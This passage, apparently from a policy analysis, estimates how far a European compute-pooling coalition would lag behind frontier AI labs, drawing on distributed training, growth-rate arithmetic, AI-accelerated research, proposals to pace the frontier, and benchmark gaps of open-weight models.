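Reinforcement learning is much easier to divide among sites, because machines can produce attempts at a task independently. Each machine needs a recent copy of the model and sends back only text. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, come to 40 gigabytes, which the 400 Gbps link could carry in under a second.

Developers often let machines use a copy of the model that is two to five updates old, so the machines can keep working while the new version is being sent. For the trillion-parameter model, sending each new version would still take 40 seconds, but no chip would have to stop.

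In 2025 Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model using attempts generated by more than 800 machines. Epoch AI reports that the machines producing attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the model, so about four-fifths of the work could be done almost anywhere. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place, which suggests that a developer with a big enough cluster still finds a single site simpler.

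Much of a lab's other work is also easy to divide between sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) lists reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and synthetic data among the jobs that its network can assign to different sites. Each experiment with a smaller model fits on one site. Since final runs account for about a tenth to a quarter of research computing, most of a coalition's chips would be useful even if the sites could not train one model together.

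The final run might not need every site either. If the medium pool were split equally among three sites, each would hold about 730,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, one site could repeat Grok 4's run in 20 days or complete a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The coalition would have to link the sites only to train a model too large for one of them.

### EuroMesh and Europe's public machines

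Some Europeans hope to use distributed training much sooner, on existing public supercomputers. A pseudonymous developer published EuroMesh, an open-source planning model, on 15 June 2026, three days after the US order against Anthropic. *Can Europe train a frontier AI model on the compute it owns?* (smashini, 2026) combines an inventory of EuroHPC machines with data on how long new data centres wait for electricity. EuroMesh estimates how much efficiency distributed training would lose, when each source of computing would become available, and which regions could take part. By its estimates, linking existing machines would be better than waiting for gigawatt sites.

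The code includes 52 tests, and anyone can run it to reproduce the figures, but the tests check the program rather than its assumptions. The main technical objection is that DiLoCo may not work as well at frontier scale as EuroMesh assumes. People who discussed the project online mostly had other objections. Several thought Europe lacked the capital and cross-border organisation for a frontier model rather than the computers, and others blamed low pay for researchers. One suggested training on the outputs of American models instead, but another replied that this wouldn't work if Washington blocked access to them.

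The machines' limited computing power is at least as serious a problem. JUPITER alone would need 20 months to repeat Grok 4's run. Even if adding the other public machines doubled the computing power and nothing was lost in linking them, the run would still take ten months. Existing machines may be available sooner, as EuroMesh argues, but they are too small to train frontier models.

Public supercomputers are also hard to use for long training runs. Users wait in a queue, a job usually has to stop after one to three days, and the chips often have no internet connection for security reasons. DiLoCo variants that let centres leave and rejoin would help with interruptions, but each centre would still have to open a connection to the others.

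European researchers have started small-scale tests of training one model across several countries. EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of Large Language Models* describes an August 2025 award of 600,000 node-hours on Leonardo, in Italy, for a 27-billion-parameter model. A second award, in November, was for 800,000 node-hours on Finland's LUMI to test training a 32-billion-parameter model across different European machines (EuroHPC JU's *Joint Proof of Concept*). Each LUMI node has four AMD chips, so the second award is 3.2 million chip-hours, under 1% of the chip-hours used to train Grok 4.

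A larger effort followed this autumn. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pre-training a model of about a trillion parameters on shared EU machines. This mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs much less computing than its size suggests. The project is good evidence that European engineers can handle a model as large as the one in the example, though a frontier run would also need far more chips.

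### Power, politics and control

In a July 2026 RAND study, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele reviewed the research, consulted experts and estimated how much power and computing Europe would need. They concluded that distributed training would substantially ease two of Europe's difficulties, finding power and getting governments to cooperate. They were more positive than the size of Europe's existing machines might suggest, because they looked mainly at what Europe could build. Distributed training adds no chips to Europe's roughly 123,000 H100-equivalents, but it could combine clusters that are individually too small into one useful resource.

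Easier access to electricity is a convincing reason to split training across several countries. Utilities are more willing to supply several medium-sized sites than one site of several gigawatts, and a coalition could join several countries' grid-connection queues at once. It could begin training at the first site to open and add the others later. If one site had to shut down temporarily to relieve the grid, the others could keep training.

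The political argument is weaker. If several countries each hosted a site, their governments could justify the cost more easily, and countries outside the EU could join without moving their money or chips abroad. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele add that Europe could build on EuroHPC JU, which already runs shared supercomputers. But EuroHPC JU also runs the gigafactory competition, which spreads sites across Europe in much the same way, and it has had to extend the deadline twice. Dividing the sites helps governments agree on where to build, but they still have to agree on how much to pay and what to train.

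RAND recommends that the EU survey its spare grid capacity and cross-border fibre, approve a set of sites in advance, and clarify how data-protection rules apply when training crosses borders. DiLoCo could make the data-protection question easier, because the sites exchange changes to the model and each can keep its training data at home. But it doesn't settle who is responsible for the result. AI World cites legal research finding that the participants and the operator of the central server would share liability, and that a careless design could leave it unclear who is responsible for what.

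Every site in such a network would also hold a complete copy of the model. Thieves would have more places to steal it from, and the model would be only as secure as the least secure site. Leicht proposes that a government that leaves the project should lose its shares, but this penalty would matter less once the model was finished, because the government could keep the copy on its territory.

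## Whether a pool could catch a frontier that keeps moving

If recent trends continue, the large pool could complete its fleet at the end of 2030 at the earliest. It could then train a model about as big as the leaders' largest of spring 2027, which would put it nearly four years behind in training scale. If its budget then stayed flat, it would fall another nine or ten months behind every year.

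### How fast the frontier is growing

| What is growing | Growth per year | Range or earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in the largest training runs | 5-fold since 2020 | 4- to 6-fold |
| Cost of those runs | 3.5-fold | – |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold since 2023 | 1.35-fold (1.25 to 1.47) in an older estimate |
| Efficiency of training methods | 3-fold | 2- to 6-fold |
| Length of training runs | 1.4-fold since 2020 | 1.3- to 1.5-fold |
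| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold since 2024 | about 6-fold in 2023 |

Epoch AI last updated its main growth rates on 5 November 2026. The rates for methods and run length, and the lower rate for chips, come from an older Epoch AI analysis. Threefold yearly growth in the efficiency of methods means a developer needs about a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same level of ability.

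The first three rows are consistent, since a developer that spends 3.5 times as much, on chips that do 1.49 times as much per dollar, gets 5.2 times the computing power. The chip figure may slightly overstate the improvement, though, because it is an average that depends on a single jump. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

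The last row shows the most important revision. Epoch AI previously estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its October 2026 estimate of 2.5-fold covers only new chips, but if the capacity added each year keeps growing at that rate, the total will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

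Training runs cannot grow twice as fast as the supply of chips forever. The leaders have managed it so far by training for longer and by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and expected similar growth in 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started 2026 with 20% of the world's AI computing power and kept growing fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, they would have 80% of it by the end of 2028. Well before then, other users would presumably outbid them for some of it.

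Growth of 5-fold and 2.5-fold a year are therefore reasonable upper and lower cases for the next few years. The leaders could grow more slowly than that in a crash or under a political agreement.

### How far behind each pool would start

Let C0 be the size of a known frontier run and g the factor by which the frontier grows each year. If a pool can manage a run of size K, and does so T years after the known run, its lag in training scale is:

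lag = T − ln(K ÷ C0) ÷ ln(g)

The second term is the time the frontier took to grow from C0 to K. We can set C0 to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the compute used to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025.

A lab needs most of its chips for experiments and other work, so suppose the large pool uses a third of its 7 million H100-equivalents for 100 days at 40% utilisation:

2.33 million × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 8 × 10^27 FLOP

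This is 16 times the compute used to train Grok 4. A frontier growing fivefold a year would reach that level in ln(16) ÷ ln(5) = 1.7 years, in spring 2027. At 2.5-fold a year, it would take three years, until mid-2028. The next table compares these dates for all three pools with the earliest dates their fleets could be complete.

| Pool | Size of run, in Grok 4s | Frontier gets there, 5-fold | Frontier gets there, 2.5-fold | Fleet complete | Lag, 5-fold | Lag, 2.5-fold |
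|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.8 | spring 2025 | spring 2025 | mid-2029 | 4.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Medium | 5 | mid-2026 | spring 2027 | mid-2030 | 4.0 years | 3.2 years |
| Large | 16 | spring 2027 | mid-2028 | end of 2030 | 3.8 years | 2.5 years |

These figures slightly favour the pools, because Grok 4 is dated by its release, while a pool would still need at least three months to train and test its model after completing the fleet. Using Epoch AI's range of 4- to 6-fold growth changes the large pool's lag only a little, to between 3.5 and 3.9 years.

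The extra money buys surprisingly little if the frontier grows 5-fold a year. The large pool has about 20 times as many chips as the small one, but it takes eighteen months longer to build, and the leaders grow 20-fold in less than two years. A coalition would do much better if it could get the large pool's chips as fast as the small pool's, but nobody can deliver 5.5 GW of finished data centres by mid-2029.

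Construction delays would far outweigh all of these differences. If every pool took as long as the EU has taken over its gigafactories, the lags against a 5-fold frontier would be 6.6, 7.5 and 8.8 years. If the large pool were complete in mid-2033, perhaps a more realistic date, it would be about six years behind.

The project could train a model earlier on rented machines. Leicht's $25 billion would rent about 330,000 H100-equivalents, and using all of them for 100 days would produce a model a little over twice the size of Grok 4. The trend passed that size around the beginning of 2026, so a model trained this way in early 2029, when Leicht hopes to deploy one, would be about three years behind in scale. The researchers would also have no chips for anything else during the training run.

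If frontier training runs grew 5-fold a year, they would reach 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP by the end of 2030, more than 400 times the size of the large pool's run. At 2.5-fold growth, they would be about ten times the size of the pool's run.

The larger number is hard to believe, because a run of 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP would need about a billion H100-equivalents for 100 days. Even if chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, that would be more than 40% of all the AI computing power sold up to that point. The 5-fold trend will almost certainly break before then.

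But a slowdown would have to begin almost immediately to shorten the large pool's starting lag by much. The lag depends on when the leaders pass 8 × 10^27 FLOP, which they would do within months on the 5-fold trend. If the frontier slowed to 2.5-fold growth a year at the start of 2028, the leaders' training run at the end of 2030 would be about 54 times the pool's, instead of more than 400 times, but the pool would still be 3.8 years behind.

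### Keeping up after the fleet is complete

Suppose the pool's own training runs grow by a factor p each year once the fleet is complete. Its lag then changes each year by:

1 − ln(p) ÷ ln(g) years

The lag stays the same if p equals g and grows if p is smaller. With a constant budget, the pool would replace its oldest chips every year with better ones, so its computing power would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar improves.

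| What the pool does | p | Change in lag per year, 5-fold frontier | Change in lag per year, 2.5-fold frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same chips | 1 | +12 months | +12 months |
| Constant budget, older estimate for chips | 1.35 | +10 months | +8 months |
| Constant budget, recent rate for chips | 1.49 | +9 months | +7 months |
| Grows as fast as world chip sales | 2.5 | +5 months | 0 |
| Grows as fast as training runs have since 2020 | 5 | 0 | −9 months |

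A large pool that completed its fleet 3.8 years behind the leaders and then kept its budget flat would be about six years behind after three more years. If the leaders slowed in 2028, the pool would still fall further behind at the higher rate for about its first three years, because it would be reaching sizes that the leaders had passed while they were growing fivefold.

If the frontier grows 5-fold a year, the pool would have to multiply its hardware spending by 5 ÷ 1.49, or 3.4, every year to stay level. The large pool spends about $75 billion a year on chips and data centres. That would have to rise to $250 billion a year later and about $850 billion the year after, which is over 3% of the core coalition's GDP and more than governments would pay. If the frontier grows 2.5-fold a year, the factor is 1.7 and spending would rise to $126 billion and then $212 billion, which governments could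 perhaps manage for a year or two in an emergency. American labs pay for their growth partly out of revenue, and I doubt any coalition could keep up with them for long without customers of its own.

### What waiting costs

Leicht estimates that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the cost of the project. The growth rates allow a rough check. To keep the same lag after starting six months late, the large pool would need more computing power by a factor of the square root of g, though each unit would be slightly cheaper. On its $300 billion of hardware, the extra cost would be:

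5-fold frontier: $300 billion × (√(5 ÷ 1.49) − 1) ≈ $250 billion

2.5-fold frontier: $300 billion × (√(2.5 ÷ 1.49) − 1) ≈ $89 billion

So Leicht's figure is about right if training runs grow only slightly faster than the supply of chips, and much too low if they keep growing fivefold. It is also far more than the $30 billion or so that a full year's delay would cost the large pool at commercial rents, because the $30 billion was calculated without considering competitors.

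If a coalition with a fixed budget started six months late, it would get somewhat better chips for the same money, but its lag would grow by four or five months.

### Whether the leaders are still on the trend

These estimates start from Grok 4, whose training run finished well over a year ago. If training compute has kept growing 5-fold a year, the largest run by now should be about ten times the size of Grok 4's, or 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Nobody outside the labs has identified a run that large, and Epoch AI still knows of none larger than Grok 4's.

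The leaders have the hardware for such a run. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online analysis of training hardware, projected that OpenAI's Abilene site would hold 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, enough to pre-train a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents and, by the same arithmetic as before, could do 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which is almost exactly on the trend.

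Sites are also still growing. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continues from Colossus 2's present size, a single site will have 2.3 million H100-equivalents in spring 2027, as many as the third of the large pool in the example. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028, more than half of the large pool's total.

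However, if OpenAI still spends about a tenth of its research computing budget on final runs, it could afford the equivalent of two to five Grok 4s this year, short of the ten needed to be on trend. Labs may prefer to spend on experiments and reinforcement learning, and to train models cheap enough to serve to millions of customers.

If the frontier paused from mid-2025 to mid-2026 and then resumed growing, the large pool's lag would fall by a year, to 2.8 years, and the medium pool's would fall to 3.0 years. The small pool's lag would not fall, because Grok 4 was already larger than the pool's training run.

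All the chips a lab uses for research may be a better measure of the frontier than its largest training run, and the data on them are better. OpenAI had about 850,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025. If that number grows fourfold a year, it will pass the large pool's 7 million in mid-2027, three and a half years before the pool is complete. It passed the medium pool's 2.2 million around September 2026, nearly four years before completion, and the small pool's total in mid-2025, about four years before completion. These lags don't depend on Grok 4, yet they are within a few months of the table's lags for a 5-fold frontier. That agreement makes me more confident in a starting lag of three and a half to four years than I would otherwise be, given the missing data on training runs.

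### Whether better methods reach followers

The pool could come closer to the leaders in capability than in training scale. How much closer depends on whether its researchers know the leaders' methods. If they do, they can get as much capability from each FLOP as OpenAI does.

Suppose methods improve by a factor m each year and the pool learns each improvement after some delay. If capability depends on computing multiplied by the efficiency of methods, then:

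lag in capability = (lag in scale × ln(g) + delay in methods × ln(m)) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(m))

This is an average of the two delays, weighted by how much each source of progress contributes. For the large pool against a 5-fold frontier, with m = 3:

No delay in methods: (3.8 × 1.61 + 0 × 1.10) ÷ 2.71 ≈ 2.3 years

One year's delay: (3.8 × 1.61 + 1 × 1.10) ÷ 2.71 ≈ 2.7 years

With 2.5-fold growth at the frontier, the lags are 1.1 and 1.7 years. Good access to methods could therefore cut the large pool's lag by a third or more, a gain that would otherwise take a lot of computing power. The formula is crude. Some methods may only pay off at a scale the pool could not reach, and the 2- to 6-fold range for methods could change these results by several months.

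Methods used to spread quickly because labs published them and researchers changed jobs. Hiring still works, and Leicht's plan sets aside billions for recruits from American labs. Publication has become much less reliable, as labs now guard their methods closely. For example, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that its evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to take out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

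A pooled project would be one of those other developers. Its recruits would bring what they knew when they left, which would be valuable at first. But the project would need about two years to get many chips, and much of that knowledge would be out of date by the time they could use it at scale.

### AI that speeds up research

The growth rates in the table mostly come from a period when people did the research. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated how far that has changed. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's benchmark results, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

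Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear specifications. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Across all developers, the figure is only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

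METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. He also notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

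Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, goes further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks that Anthropic has already met the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration in its safety policy. The policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

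If training compute still grows fivefold a year, better methods have to account for the rest of the speed-up. On the simple model above, methods would improve about ninefold a year if progress ran at 1.4 times the old pace, and more than 30-fold at 1.9 times, compared with threefold before. I would not take the last figure literally, since benchmark scores may not follow this model so closely, but the direction is clear. A follower that learned everything a year late would have needed three times as much computing to compensate at the old pace, and would need at least nine times as much at the new one.

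Faster progress also makes a lag measured in years misleading. If the leaders now make two years' worth of progress at the old pace in one year, a follower two years behind is missing what used to be four years' worth.

A speed-up in AI progress can leave a pool behind even if AI did not cause it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A pool that had planned in 2023 to match the frontier of 2026 would have fallen far short, even if it had forecast training compute perfectly.

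The pool could use AI agents too, and Leicht budgets for them. But it would have to use models that American companies were willing to sell, while those companies' own researchers could use stronger ones not yet on the market. It would also have fewer chips to run them on. The same computing power can run more agents each year: world capacity for running them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Everyone benefits from this, but whoever has the most chips gains the most extra AI researchers.

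How much further the speed-up can go is in dispute. If AI takes over research completely, it could find better methods for building AI, and the improved AI could then find still better ones, all without new hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies the need for computing power to run experiments as the best objection to this idea. A million automated researchers would make little progress if they all had to wait for the same chips.

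If computing power does not limit automated research, the labs that automate first could pull away before the pool's first site opens. If computing power does limit it, the lead would grow more slowly, but the leading labs would still have many more chips for experiments. The pool does better in the second case, and best if automated research soon hits a limit that more chips cannot remove.

### What could slow the leaders

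Money is the most obvious constraint on how fast the frontier can move. In May 2026 Epoch AI noted that capital spending already consumed most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the buildout. If this spending outgrows the cash their businesses bring in, they will have to borrow or use up their savings.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance frontier labs. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annual revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing it. Most of the lenders relied on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, companies that designed or sell the equipment. But investors also lent $4.5 billion for chips without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Broadcom and two investment firms want to finance over 20 GW for frontier labs in the same way by 2028.

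On this evidence, Epoch AI's view that finance is not the immediate limit looks right for the next year or so, but it is much less reassuring about 2028 and after. By Epoch's own figures, the world may spend about $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2027. Once the leading labs use most of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth in computing power would require spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even with better chips. Spending would then reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and over $7 trillion in 2029, the latter roughly 7% of the world's present output. It will not grow that fast unless AI is already transforming the economy.

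A financial crash would help a pool by slowing the frontier and making chips and half-built data centres cheap. A government with a four-year budget could buy while private companies were selling. But a crash would also persuade many finance ministries that AI had been a bubble, so the project might lose its funding when the money would buy the most.

Training runs will also stop getting longer. A run that takes too long ends up with older chips and methods than one that started later, so at some point a developer does better to wait. Epoch AI puts that point at about nine months (range 6 to 14) and estimates that the largest runs will reach it around May 2027 (range August 2025 to September 2029). Without the 1.4-fold yearly growth in run length, overall growth would fall from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold. *Slowdown After 2028* reports that the raw computing power of frontier training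 systems grew at that same rate between 2022 and 2026, and projects a larger slowdown after 2028. At 3.6-fold growth from mid-2025, the large pool would start 3.3 years behind instead of 3.8. However, developers could respond by using more chips, in bigger clusters or across several sites.

The pool could also train on its entire fleet for nine months, instead of on a third of it for 100 days. That would make the model about eight times larger and cut the lag by some fifteen months. But it would be a reckless way to use $300 billion of hardware, because no chips would be left for experiments and a design mistake might not show until most of the money was gone.

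### Proposals to slow down on purpose

Some of the pressure to slow the frontier comes from inside the labs. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower improvements in capability, though he added that "progress will still seem fast" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

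He followed this in November with an outline for legislation. Its central idea for followers is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much stronger new model to improve the next one. A government agency could extend the period. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day waiting period. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company has also delayed training its next model.

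The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much these measures would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
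| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimates all have wide ranges, and the one in the first row is based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model.

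Even the largest of these delays, five months, is only about a ninth of the large pool's 3.8-year lag. A coalition that took six months longer to agree on its sites would lose all of that gain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate for safety, and it would barely help a follower catch up.

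The waiting period could matter less for the lag itself than for how much AI-run research widens it, because it would delay a leader's use of one model to build a better one. If the agency extended the wait to a year, a lab's researchers would spend that year working with a model not much better than those on sale, and the pool's researchers might have nearly the same tools. But the rule would presumably bind American labs' customers too, so a pool that relied on American agents would also have to wait.

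A real freeze could let the pools catch up. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. If the leaders kept up their fivefold growth until the start of 2028 and then stopped, their largest run would have reached about 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP. The large pool could match that in 116 days using its whole fleet, and the medium pool would need about a year.

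An agreement strict enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from training more capable models would be unlikely to let a group of allied governments match their existing ones a few years later. The coalition might get an exemption to train models up to the level at which the frontier was frozen, or a share in whatever body supervised the agreement, and its chips would give it some weight in the negotiations. Without an exemption, it could use its several gigawatts of data centres only to train smaller models and run existing ones.

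## What late and less wealthy developers have achieved

Four companies founded in 2023 offer a rough test of how far money and chips translate into capability. xAI, an American company now called SpaceXAI, bought chips faster than almost anyone. Moonshot and DeepSeek, in China, had far fewer because US export controls kept them from getting the best ones. Mistral, in France, could buy the same chips as American companies but had much less money.

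### Latecomers with plenty of money

Elon Musk's xAI caught up with the leading developers in a little over two years. In July 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Grok 4 first, though OpenAI overtook it a month later with GPT-5. xAI is the best evidence that a newcomer can reach the frontier, and it took about as long as Leicht allows for his project. But it had a huge supply of chips within a year and a half of starting, and seems to have needed them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size.

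Musk told SpaceX staff in November that the company was no longer keeping up in AI, and renting chips to competitors now pays better than developing Grok, according to a New York Times report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity it ordered, and Google pays about $800 million a month. Together they would pay about $47 billion a year, a quarter more than the medium pool's yearly budget. Such rentals bring in over half of SpaceX's revenue, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

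The company had plenty of hardware. Its AI division's capital spending was $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The small pool would have less than that for chips and buildings over four years. Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, an enthusiastic investor's commentary, puts the company's capacity at 1.4 GW in October. Connecting the hardware was harder. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that engineers ran into delays and mismatched chips when they connected Colossus 1 to the company's other data centres. A coalition with several sites and several generations of chips could have the same trouble.

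SpaceX's rental business suggests that a coalition could limit its losses if it built data centres but failed to produce a good model. It could rent out the data centres, probably to the American labs it had hoped not to depend on, as long as demand stayed as strong as it is now.

Meta has had more success recently. It released its first Llama model in February 2023 and for a time had some of the best open-weight models, but Llama 4 disappointed users in spring 2025. Meta then paid over $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new superintelligence lab, and recruited researchers with very large pay packages. By the end of 2025, the lab had about a million H100-equivalents.

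In October 2026, its Muse Wonder model came second on GDPval-AA, which ranks models on real work tasks, according to 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It scored 1,857, against 1,866 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 1,846 for Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A nine-point lead on this kind of scale means winning about 51% of direct comparisons. But Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Muse Wonder on Artificial Analysis' broader Intelligence Index, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026).

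About sixteen months after it reorganised, Meta had nearly caught up with the leaders but had not passed them. It began with years of experience and a capital budget larger than the large pool's. In June Leicht cited both xAI and Meta as evidence that even well-funded labs just behind the frontier were struggling. SpaceXAI still fits that description, but Meta appears to be doing better than it was then.

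### Chinese labs and the size of the gap

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far it trails the best closed models on public sale. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a closed model on public sale had reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index, which rates old and new models on a common scale.

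On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Amazon did worse, despite a capital budget of about $220 billion this year. Its open-weight model Ergo came out on 1 December with a lag of 175 days. Most of Amazon's chips serve Anthropic and other customers, so the budget is a poor measure of how hard Amazon tried.

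The lag of open-weight models has varied but has not disappeared. At release, it was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 last July. Dborin's *Prediction* used the history of the gap to forecast that an open-weight model would draw level on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

Stricter tests give larger gaps. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, compared 35 models on 16 sets of tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains that the method treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and CAISI finds the values that best fit the results under this formula:

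probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

Overall, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek had reported, the lag was only two months. V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on public mathematics tests, but it scored 44% against 78% on a private test of moving software between programming languages. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, but it chose its tests in advance, and *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found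 a similar pattern, with open models 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones.

Epoch AI combines several cybersecurity tests into one index. In October, the best open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 160. That falls between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

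Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests on the previous version, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on 70 short tasks, and a model seven months older in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

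Epoch AI has also measured the gap on its general index (Epoch AI, 2026) and, in *Open-weight models*, on a test of furniture assembly from photographs.

| Test | Date | Open-weight model | Lag in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| General index, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best available | 4 months on average |
| Five fields, some private tests, NIST | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
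| Cybersecurity, AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Visual reasoning, Epoch AI | September 2026 | Best available | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing it. A low hacking score for a Moonshot model may therefore reflect the company's choice as well as its ability.

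All of these gaps probably understate how far behind the followers are, because they are measured between release dates and the leading American labs have stronger unreleased models. Moonshot also has its models before it releases them, but the American labs have more to hold back.

The measurements also show only how long ago the leaders were at the follower's level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. If the leaders covered that distance in three months while progressing twice as fast as the follower does, the follower will need six months.

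### What a shortage of chips costs

Chinese labs have come this close with far fewer chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Moonshot and DeepSeek don't publish comparable figures, but according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Moonshot competes on "far, far fewer resources" than OpenAI and Anthropic.

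It is possible to estimate how large a lag such a shortage ought to cause. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and better methods are worth another 3-fold, effective computing grows 15-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power and equally good methods would then be behind by:

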